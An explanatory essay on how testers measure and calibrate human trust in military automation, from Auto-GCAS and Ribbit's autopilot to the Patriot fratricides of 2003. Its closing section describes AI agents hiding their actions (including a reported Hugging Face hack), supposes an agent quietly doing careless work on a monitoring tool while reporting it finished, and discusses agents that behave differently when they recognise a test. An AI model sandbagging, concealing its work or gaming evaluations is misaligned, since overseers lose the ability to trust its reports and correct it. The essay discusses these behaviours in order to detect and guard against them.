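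The gunners also rated the vehicle's autonomous ability low, although they did not use its self-driving functions. Brewer and colleagues suggest that they may have picked up the opinion from the operators. Distrust may have spread between people here, as it seemed to spread between vehicles in the Minecraft experiment. Testers who want each soldier's own opinion should collect it before the crew discusses the run.

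All of these averages come from very few people. The vehicle ratings are consistent with seven sets of answers from operators and six from gunners. The crews had only eight soldiers, so some probably answered more than once. Opinions also differed widely. The standard deviation of operators' trust in the cameras was 32.6, larger than the average.

The researchers also ran transcripts of four gunnery runs through software that sorts words into categories. Words about perceiving, such as "look" and "heard", typically made up 6 to 8 per cent of what the crews said, compared with about 2.7 per cent of ordinary language. In the lowest-scoring run, the figure was about 4 per cent. Brewer and colleagues think such words could become an indicator of how well a team is working, and perhaps of trust. A simpler explanation is that crews talk less about seeing targets when they haven't found any. Four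 runs are too few to show which explanation is right, and the analysis doesn't show that the words are related to trust rather than to good shooting.

### A threshold that rises at takeoff and landing

Averages like these don't show how trust changes from minute to minute. A Canadian study tried to follow it through whole flights. From 2021 to 2023 the Toronto company Ribbit tested a small two-seat aeroplane with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. A pilot could sit on board and switch the software off at any time, or supervise from a ground station and take over by remote control. The tests produced about 200 hours of data from the moving aircraft, in summer and winter and in strong crosswinds.

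Ribbit flew these tests to develop and demonstrate the software. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) later used the data to study trust. They asked two test pilots and three test engineers, who had all worked on the flights, to review cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs of the aircraft's movements. Each person then estimated how much they had trusted the software during a sequence, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (absolutely), and a threshold, the least trust they would have needed to leave the software in control.

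In this model, a person takes over when the threshold exceeds their trust. Suppose a pilot's trust stays at 0.7 for a whole flight, while the threshold is 0.2 during taxi, 0.6 at takeoff, 0.4 in cruise and 0.8 at landing (these numbers are invented). The pilot will take over only at landing, when the threshold rises above 0.7. A tester who mistook the takeover for a loss of trust would look for a failure that had not occurred.

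The threshold was very low during taxi, because the aircraft moved slowly and had little to hit. Pilots still sometimes took over, mainly because they got impatient when the software accelerated and braked more gently than they would have. The engineers thought the same behaviour showed the system working as designed. Wang and colleagues say the pilots' impatience raised the threshold. But an impatient pilot has not necessarily lost confidence in the machine, so it might be clearer to record impatience as a separate reason for taking over.

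During takeoff, the threshold rose with the aircraft's speed. The crew had to watch the centreline, the engine and the remaining runway, and the software had to switch smoothly from rolling along the ground to climbing. A sudden dip of the nose just after lift-off alarmed pilots even when the aircraft was safe and stable. The threshold fell again once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or engine failure.

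Trust grew slowly in cruise, where the software held its path more precisely than the test pilot and gave a smoother ride. Wang and colleagues think pilots' experience with ordinary autopilots also helped, though it may have raised their expectations too. An exception was testing in which the aircraft is rocked back and forth at different speeds so engineers can learn how it responds. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were at the controls than when the software was, even though they knew the software had finer control.

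The threshold rose fastest and peaked at landing, when the aircraft had to lose energy close to the ground with little room to correct a mistake. It returned to the taxi level once the aircraft had left the runway.

Photographs from the cockpit fit this account. When perceived risk was higher, as at takeoff and landing, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software, ready to take the controls. During taxi and cruise, the pilot's hands were relaxed. Hand position is an appealing measure because a camera can record it without interrupting anyone, and it can change well before a pilot takes over. But a careful pilot might guard the switch at takeoff even with a completely trusted autopilot, since a second's delay could be fatal. To tell whether a hovering hand shows distrust, testers would have to compare it across takeoffs, for example before and after a software update.

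The study's main weakness is that participants rated their trust only after the flights, from recordings, when they already knew how every flight had ended. They were also supposed to consider the number and timing of takeovers and any "precautionary body language". The hand positions therefore helped to produce the trust curves and can't independently confirm them. Nor can the curves confirm the intervention rule. If participants inferred from a takeover that their trust must have been below the threshold, the curves will fit the rule whether or not it is correct.

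A proper test would record both quantities before any takeover. Before each flight, pilots could say what chance of a bad landing they would tolerate before taking over, and during the approach they could say how likely they thought a bad landing was. The model would predict a takeover whenever the estimated chance exceeded the tolerated one, so the test could show the model to be wrong.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred trust after the fact and call for controlled tests with quantitative measures. They also had to withhold details of the proprietary technology. The paper shows sample curves but does not report how many times pilots took over in 200 hours. Five of its seven authors work for Ribbit, and readers cannot check the claim that the software "always outperformed" the pilot in cruise.

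Even so, the idea of a moving threshold is useful for planning tests. Cruise took up most of a typical flight and gave pilots the least reason to intervene. If testers divide takeovers by hours flown, a programme can lower its takeover rate by flying longer cruises. Takeovers per landing would be a better measure of whether pilots trust the software to land.

### Nuisance activations and saves

On the F-16, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto-GCAS, can take control of the aircraft from the pilot. Engineers had worked on the system since 1983 or earlier, and it met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides published by ASASI, a society of air-safety investigators. The pilots' opinion mattered because they could switch the system off.

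*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports the reasons 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base gave for trusting the system. The most important was that it did not interfere when they didn't need it. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which was no help to an unconscious pilot, and pilots had learned to distrust them because of frequent false alarms.

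The designers used flight tests to find out what pilots would regard as interference. Pilots flew toward the ground in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had been at that moment, so that the researchers could tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The results gave the designers a "nuisance budget", the period within which the system has to act. It starts when an automatic recovery would no longer be a nuisance and ends at the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

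This method measured time rather than height, which previous efforts had used. That makes sense because a fighter at 1,000 metres has far less time left in a steep dive than in a shallow descent. The method also based the limit on pilots' behaviour. A questionnaire about acceptable warnings would have been cheaper but perhaps less reliable, since pilots might not know their own limits until they see the ground coming.

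The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" above "avoid collision". This order could save more lives if it makes pilots less likely to switch the system off. Suppose a cautious version would prevent every crash while it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off on one flight in five. If crashes are equally likely on all flights, it would prevent 80 per cent of them. A version that waits longer and prevents 98 per cent of crashes while it is on would prevent 97 per cent overall if pilots left it on for 99 flights in 100.

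Test pilots gave Lyons and colleagues other reasons. They had seen the system work reliably in testing. It recovered the aircraft the way they had learned to, with a wings-level pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Two arrows on the head-up display moved toward each other as the aircraft approached a possible collision, so pilots could see when the system was about to act. It isn't possible to tell from the interviews how much each feature contributed, because every pilot had experienced a system with all of them. Test pilots also had better opportunities to see the system perform than pilots in an ordinary squadron would have.

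Ho, Sadler and colleagues later interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), during the first year of the study. The pilots generally liked Auto-GCAS and, in the researchers' judgement, trusted it appropriately. They kept a "healthy skepticism", tended to blame faults on hardware, and took account of the lives it had saved. The researchers were surprised that pilots didn't think an activation would damage anyone's reputation. This matters for testing because pilots who feared embarrassment might switch the system off or not report what it did.

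Confirmed saves are persuasive. When a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 during training, the system rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the pilot later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system. Joseph Lyons, who led the test-pilot study, said in an Air University article that the system had saved four pilots since 2014. With so few saves across the fleet, most F-16 pilots could only have heard about them secondhand.

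A list of saves shows that the system has worked when pilots needed it, but not how often it fails. Even if pilots had faced exactly four imminent crashes and the system had prevented all four, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The case for high reliability is mainly that engineers designed the system to prevent up to 98 per cent of historical accidents of this type and tested it extensively. A pilot who trusts it because of the saves may trust it about the right amount, but for a weak reason, and could lose that trust after one well-publicised failure.

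The possibility of overtrust came up in both sets of interviews. The arrows that help a pilot anticipate a recovery also show how close the aircraft can get to the ground before the recovery starts. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use this information to fly more aggressively, and Ho and colleagues also found that the cue could change how pilots fly. Interviews are a poor way to find out whether it does, since few pilots would volunteer that they were taking more risks. Flight recordings from before and after installation would be better evidence, if the missions and training areas were similar.

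These are the best field studies of trust in this group because they examined a finished system in use in ordinary squadrons. But Auto-GCAS is an assistive system with one job, and pilots came to trust it partly because it leaves them alone for almost the whole flight, which an uncrewed wingman can't do.

### The X-62A and trust in a dogfight

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test software in flight. In 2023 it flew with machine-learning software as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* quotes Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, calling it a "transformational moment".

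Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that in May 2024 Air Force Secretary Kendall sat in the front seat while AI flew the aircraft in pursuit of a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. The ride took some courage, but it didn't measure trust. Kendall was one passenger, and his department was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-enabled aircraft, so he had reason to get in regardless of how well he expected the AI to fly. His example might make pilots more willing to try such software, but it couldn't help them judge when to rely on it.

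In April 2026 the software flew 27 intercepts against a T-38 jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor that tracked the target. This data was harder to work with. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data, according to Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. A parallel project tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

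The Air Force announced these results in August as completed intercepts, without any measure of trust. They show that the sensor, software and flight controls can work together against a real aircraft, but they are weak evidence of reliability. Even if there were only 27 attempts and all succeeded, the true failure rate could be more than 10 per cent, and a cooperative T-38 is easier to intercept than an enemy aircraft trying to escape.

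The DARPA programme set out to measure trust, mostly in a different aircraft. In DARPA's *ACE*, the aims are to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust". When a pilot already trusts the software too much, calibrating trust means reducing it, which conflicts with the aim of increasing it.

Air Force test pilots at the University of Iowa flew L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physiological responses. I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* explains that researchers wanted to know how well pilots would trust AI to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. The software generated commands that a safety pilot in the cockpit carried out, according to the article *Automating Flight Control*.

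This arrangement exposed pilots to real acceleration and danger without giving untested software control of the jet. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because a pilot who relaxes during a dogfight may trust either the software or the safety pilot, who can refuse a command that would fly them into the ground. Researchers could tell which by sometimes telling the pilot that a human had chosen the manoeuvres, then comparing the pilot's attention and heart rate.

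The programme also considered where pilots pointed their heads, and miles per disengagement, a measure borrowed from self-driving cars. Miles per disengagement suits dogfights poorly because two jets can fight over a short distance and then fly a hundred uneventful miles home, which would dominate the figure. Disengagements per engagement would avoid this problem. Head direction is more informative, since a pilot who is supposed to be managing the battle but keeps watching the dogfight is not relying on the software very much.

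Other work for the programme tried to influence trust as well as measure it. The company SoarTech tested a cockpit display that showed pilots how trustworthy the AI was, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). Smith and Schnell report in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* that a system for calibrating pilots' attention raised task performance and trust and lowered mental workload. The performance and workload results are good whether or not the pilots' trust needed to rise.

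### Fighters that direct drones

The fighter trials of 2026 came closest to the partnership the Air Force wants. Before the new drones were ready, an F-22 pilot had directed an older uncrewed jet, an MQ-20, through a set mission profile. The pilot used a tablet-like interface connected to the fighter's systems, according to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*. In February, Military Times (2026) reported on another F-22 and MQ-20 demonstration at Edwards. It also reported that a YFQ-42A, the rival to Anduril's YFQ-44A, had flown for more than four hours under a ground operator's control.

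The Air Force also worked up to the YFQ-44A's July missile shot in stages. The drone first carried inert weapons so that engineers could check how it handled. They then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon, and whether the drone carried out an operator's commands precisely in a simulated environment, according to the Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Operators need all of this to work before they can reasonably trust the drone with a weapon, but these tests don't show whether operators actually trust it.

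In its account of the October flight, quoted by D'Urso, the Air Force calls the F-22 pilot who directed the YFQ-44A an airborne "quarterback". Before the flight, Anduril said it had worked through the control system in software and hardware tests.

The account describes what the drone did but includes no measure of the pilot's trust, so it is unclear whether the pilot turned to other work after each directive or kept watching the drone. An eye tracker in the F-22 could have shown which the pilot did.

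*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by November, software from the company Shield AI had enabled the drones to fly in formation and carry out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. This coordination makes trust both more necessary and harder for a pilot to calibrate, because an odd turn by one drone could be a fault or a sensible response to another drone that the pilot isn't watching.

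### Field and laboratory evidence

Published accounts of these trials contain very different kinds of evidence about trust.

| Trial | People relying on the machine | Evidence about trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Carson, 2020 | 12 soldiers | Ratings, debriefs and speech |
| Optionally piloted aircraft, 2021–2023 | 2 pilots and 3 engineers | Ratings made later from recordings |
| Auto-GCAS test-pilot study | 15 test pilots | Survey and interviews |
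| ACE flights in the L-29 | Air Force test pilots | Body signals and other behaviour |
| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | Flight-test crews | None reported, equipment demonstration |
| F-22 with YFQ-44A, 2026 | One fighter pilot | None reported, equipment demonstration |

Real crews have something to lose, which experiments can only imitate with money or virtual acid. Some of the most useful findings in these trials would have been hard to get from students at a desk. Fear of dying can keep a crew member's hand near a switch during a real landing but not a simulated one, and pilots may distrust a recovery manoeuvre because it differs from their years of flight training, which students lack.

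Experience may also change the results. In Shaw's experiment, one faulty drone lowered some students' trust in the others, but a study of fighter pilots found no evidence of this. Lyons told PsyPost that the pilot study had realistic scenarios and the kind of participants who would use such drones, but that the result needed replication. Pilots may be better at judging machines individually, or the effect may have been too small for the study to detect. It would be unwise to assume that student results apply to aircrews until both groups have been given the same task.

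Field trials are much weaker at showing why trust changes. No trial in the table has a published comparison with a similar crew that used a different machine. Soldiers at Fort Carson encountered new cameras, displays and vehicles all at once, so their low ratings could be a reaction to any of them.

The crews are also unusual, because test pilots are trained to look for faults and usually know the engineers who can fix them. They may take over sooner than ordinary pilots or, knowing it is temporary, tolerate behaviour that ordinary pilots would not. Even if a machine satisfies test pilots, a programme still has to find out how tired junior officers will use it.

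Even when researchers measured trust, they rarely published both how often the machine failed and how often its users expected it to fail. Readers can see that soldiers trusted one machine little and F-16 pilots trusted another quite a lot, but they can't calculate how far either group's expectations were from the machine's actual failure rate.

A programme could get better evidence from flights it already intends to make. Suppose Ribbit had two equally safe versions of its landing software, one of which gave a rougher ride. Each pilot could make 20 landings with each version, in random order, and give a rating after every landing. If the pilots took over more often with the rougher version, the ride would be the likely cause, since the same people would have flown the same aircraft with both versions. Two pilots could not represent all pilots, but the comparison would be much stronger evidence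 than memories of old recordings. Ribbit could also publish the number of takeovers without disclosing any of its code.

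## Failures after acceptance and the case for repeated testing

A better landing trial would still test only one version of the software, with particular pilots, in the conditions of those weeks. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows how much can change after a machine enters service. Nineteen years after the Army first fielded it, crews shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew.

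Patriot's computer sorts what its radar detects into aircraft and several kinds of missile. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for fighting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. He points out that Patriot works lower down, where the air is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely.

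The Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode. In 1991, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which move too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic. The results looked good, and the Army came to rely on the mode despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

### What the tests had covered

Razin and Alexander report that before 2003, testing against aircraft consisted of a few live intercepts, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Three hundred simulated flights without an error would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate was below 1 per cent. Coalition aircraft then flew about 41,000 sorties, so an error rate of 1 per cent would have meant about 410 misidentified flights. Many of the real flights also had features that no test had included.

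Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and crew training never covered it. The Army assumed that crews would catch the errors, but no one tested whether they could.

The Army dealt better with a fault in its newest Patriot missile, the PAC-3. FlightGlobal's *Overcoming recent test failures will be crucial to US ballistic missile defence* reports that three of seven missiles failed to launch in operational tests in early 2002, after eleven development tests had succeeded. The *Annual Report FY 2003* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says the Army sent the missile to war before it had demonstrated the standard tactic of firing two in quick succession. But engineers had corrected a software fault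 behind one early failure, and in Iraq the tactic worked against two ballistic missiles. Someone was responsible for making the missile launch, but apparently nobody was responsible for what happened when a crew trusted a computer that could be wrong.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles during the 41,000 friendly sorties. Patriot probably succeeded in all nine. This record was a good reason to trust Patriot against missiles, but it was no evidence of how well the system would avoid firing on friendly aircraft.

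The ratio also changed how likely an alert was to be correct. Suppose Patriot recognised every missile and mistook one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It would have raised nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so about four in five alerts would have been wrong. In an attack by 900 missiles with 1,000 friendly sorties in the air, the same system would have raised 900 true alarms and one false one. The board says Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. Crews who had learned to trust its alerts in such attacks would have overtrusted them in Iraq, even if the computer worked as before.

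Friendly aircraft were supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The board found that the encrypted version of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

### A Tornado on its way home

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the accident that followed.

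A Patriot battery that was watching for ballistic missiles picked up the Tornado. Its computer also checked for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria for identifying them were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The descending Tornado met these criteria, and a symbol on the crew's screen marked it as a missile coming straight at them.

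The battery sent an IFF signal and got no answer because the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

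The crew had followed the rules for self-defence, and US Central Command reached the same conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry thought that if this crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

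According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. A crew trained to question the computer might have saved the aircraft if it had a minute, but it could hardly have contacted anyone in ten seconds. In that case, the better remedy would have been to narrow the computer's criteria for identifying a missile.

### An order that fired a missile

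After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot, so batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could then stay in automatic mode without being able to fire.

Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. At the end of the PAC-3's flight, its seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

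The standby rule was a reasonable precaution, but it created a new hazard. One rehearsal with a false track and the computer in automatic mode would probably have revealed it. A policy of retesting after every software update would not have required that rehearsal, because only the procedure had changed.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Razin and Alexander say operators in both cases had the time and ability to recognise that the tracks were not missiles. Both views can be right, since a crew can have a way to stop a shot without having any practice in doubting the computer.

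### The missing test

An operational test with ordinary crews and realistic traffic was the evaluation most likely to have caught both problems. Nearly all the tracks would have been friendly. Testers would have added a few missiles, some false tracks, aircraft with dead transponders, and broken radio links. They would then have counted the friendly tracks that crews fired on as well as the missiles that crews missed.

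Hawley found that human-factors evaluations of Patriot had relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. These could not have replaced such a test, because operators new to a system "don't know what they don't know". By Hawley's own account, an unpublished 1992 paper also warned of these problems but did not persuade system developers.

The Army later tested software meant to correct the faults seen in Iraq. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. The crews had not reached the required standard in training, so planners rewrote parts of the test to work around them. This made it hard to tell whether a bad result came from the software or the crew. The request to release the software mostly left out the problems with human performance, and another test would not have helped if nobody had to act on the results.

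### Why a passed test expires

By 2003 the Army had changed Patriot's software, mission and crew training. Machines that learn add further changes. Razin and Alexander describe how a model can drift as the world diverges from its training data, and how learning can change a system's behavior in some settings but not others. Tactics also change quickly in a war, and soldiers find untested uses for a machine.

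Updates can make a system's test results out of date within months. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002* describes a major programme office that implied its operational test was irrelevant after 18 months because the system had changed so much. If the system had changed that much, it needed to be tested again.

People change even when the machine works well. Michael Vane, the general who asked Hawley's team to investigate, wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A long run of correct alerts gives crews less reason to check. After 1991 the Army also cut training and used less experienced crews. Hawley adds that operators still move on before they become truly proficient, so the soldiers using a system may not be the ones whose performance justified trusting it.

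The Army kept testing new versions of Patriot's software. DOT&E approved a smaller test than planned for one version, in 2009 and 2010, because the changes were less extensive than expected. It reported that another version went through a user test and a follow-up regression test in 2012, and it also describes a full operational test that ended in November 2017. Matching the test to the size of the software change saves money, but it misses changes in crews and surroundings. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

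### What retesting would need

The Patriot case suggests several events that should trigger a new test.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Software update or learning in service | Old tests, plus cases that the change could affect |
| New region, mission or enemy tactic | Crewed trials with the new mix of friends and enemies |
| New operating procedure | A rehearsal with false alarms |
| New crew, or a long period without faults | Operators' forecasts and their response to planted faults |
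| Near miss or unexplained action | The same situation, before the machine faces it again |

DOT&E's 2002 report also proposed "lead-the-fleet" testing, in which operators use a few systems more heavily than the rest so that faults appear in those first. An air force could give an update to five drones and fly them twice as often as the others. This would help it find software faults, but not complacency among the other drones' crews.

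Testers should measure trust at each retest, using the same questions and the same kinds of planted fault, to check that trust still rises and falls with the machine's performance.

When a test finds a dangerous mismatch between crew and machine, somebody also needs the power to restrict what the machine may do until somebody retrains the crew or fixes the machine. Hawley describes a gap in the Army's rules. Programme managers had to submit a plan for correcting equipment faults before the equipment was released, but when the independent evaluator found faults in training, it could only inform the commands responsible.

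It is best to agree beforehand on how many failures will reduce a machine's latitude. Suppose a drone loses some latitude whenever it fails three or more times in a block of 100 tasks. If its true failure rate is 1 per cent, it will lose latitude by chance in about 8 per cent of blocks. If the rate has risen to 3 per cent, the rule will catch the problem in only 58 per cent of blocks. A stricter rule would catch more unreliable drones but would also restrict more drones that are still reliable.

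Withdrawing latitude in a crisis can be very dangerous. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. A narrower restriction might not have worked either. If commanders had banned only shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles after the Tornado shootdown, Patriot would still have shot down the F/A-18, because the system had reported a ballistic missile.

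### Repairing trust, or needing less of it

After a failure, crews may distrust a machine even once engineers have fixed it. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, report mixed evidence on how a robot can regain trust. Apologies work better soon after the mistake, and explanations work less well when the mistake was severe. Denials and promises have had inconsistent effects. People tend to regain trust as they watch the robot complete tasks successfully, so that trust is at least connected to its performance.

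Repairing trust is only worthwhile if the lower trust is no longer justified. After the shootdown of the Tornado, Patriot crews needed to trust the computer's alerts less until somebody had dealt with the causes. An on-screen apology that restored their trust before then might have made the second shootdown more likely.

In July 2026, Webb and Hunt proposed aiming for "satisficing" trust, or enough trust for the task and situation. A team might let a slow rover map an empty building alone, but take control of an unreliable drone near civilians. If trust is too low for a task, the team can try to raise it, or give a person more control so that the task requires less trust.

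Under one proposal, team members would complete a short survey before a mission and be briefed on how the robots make decisions and where they may fail. They would also agree on when to raise or lower the robots' autonomy. During the mission, indirect signs of trust, such as overrides and movement, would replace questionnaires. In one experiment, 22 people each worked with two robots in an area of about 200 square metres, and the researchers deliberately interrupted communications. Changes in trust were correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. The study was small and didn't test the whole proposal, and the correlation can't show whether loss of trust disrupted the movements or disrupted movements reduced trust.

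"Enough trust to cooperate" is also an incomplete target, because people can trust a machine too much, as the Patriot crews did. Webb and Hunt partly address excessive trust with "trust dampening", such as warning people when a task may exceed a robot's abilities. The pre-mission survey would be more useful if someone compared its answers with the robot's recent record and raised or lowered people's trust to match.

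Their proposal would also let a robot estimate how much its partners trust it and try to repair that trust when it falls. This could be risky, since a supervisor who starts overriding a robot may have noticed a real fault. Someone should check for a fault before the robot tries to regain the supervisor's trust.

### What software agents add

Patriot's testers could, in principle, have reproduced the airspace conditions over Iraq. For today's software agents, a realistic copy of the task may not be enough, because an agent can succeed once and fail on the next try, or behave differently depending on what the task appears to be for.

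An agent that gets a task right 97 per cent of the time will get it right five times in a row only 86 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent, so one success is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If a job has ten such steps and the agent never corrects an error, it will finish without a mistake only 74 per cent of the time. Testers therefore need to repeat each task and vary its details.

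Agents can also hide what they do, as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face at times tried to. An agent could hide poor work in the same way. Suppose it writes careful code for a billing program but careless code for a tool that monitors other agents, and reports both jobs as finished. A supervisor could deal with an open refusal much more easily. A tester who had measured the agent on only one of these jobs would misjudge it on the other. Testers could look for such differences by giving the agent matched tasks under different descriptions.

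An agent might also recognise a test from small signs, such as invented names or unusually tidy files. Estimates of reliability assume that tests resemble service, but an agent that can tell the two apart may behave differently in each, though not necessarily worse in service. Thirty thousand tests without a failure would then be evidence only of how it behaves in tests. Running more of them would make the estimate of its reliability in tests more precise, but would not show how reliable it is in service.

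Reviewers can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of the agent's real work without announcing which jobs they will inspect. But any mistakes they find will have already affected someone.

### Stoppable insiders and earned latitude

One response is to rely less on tests and treat a capable agent like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. An authorised person would always need a way to stop the agent in the middle of a task. Banks are similarly cautious with trusted employees when they require a second person to approve a large payment.

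This approach limits the damage even when test results are misleading. It takes time, because people have to approve actions and restrict access, and some useful work will not get done. Stopping an agent halfway can also cause harm, for example if it has moved half of a company's files, so engineers have to design a safe way to stop it. Above all, the person in charge has to notice that something is wrong. Hawley warns that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

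The other response is to give an agent more freedom as evidence from monitored work accumulates. This gets more value from a good agent and uses evidence from the conditions in which the agent is used. But some of the failures that reveal its limits will harm real people, and major updates mean gathering much of the evidence again. The monitor's errors also weaken the evidence. If it catches only half of all failures, 300 jobs with no detected failure support a failure rate below about 2 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that a perfect monitor would support.

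A programme can use evidence to decide how often people review a machine's work, while keeping the stop control and the strictest limits on access. A drone with a good record might search for longer without approval but still need permission to fire. The programme would have to pay for the monitoring and for the people who can stop the drone, and those people would need regular practice with planted faults.
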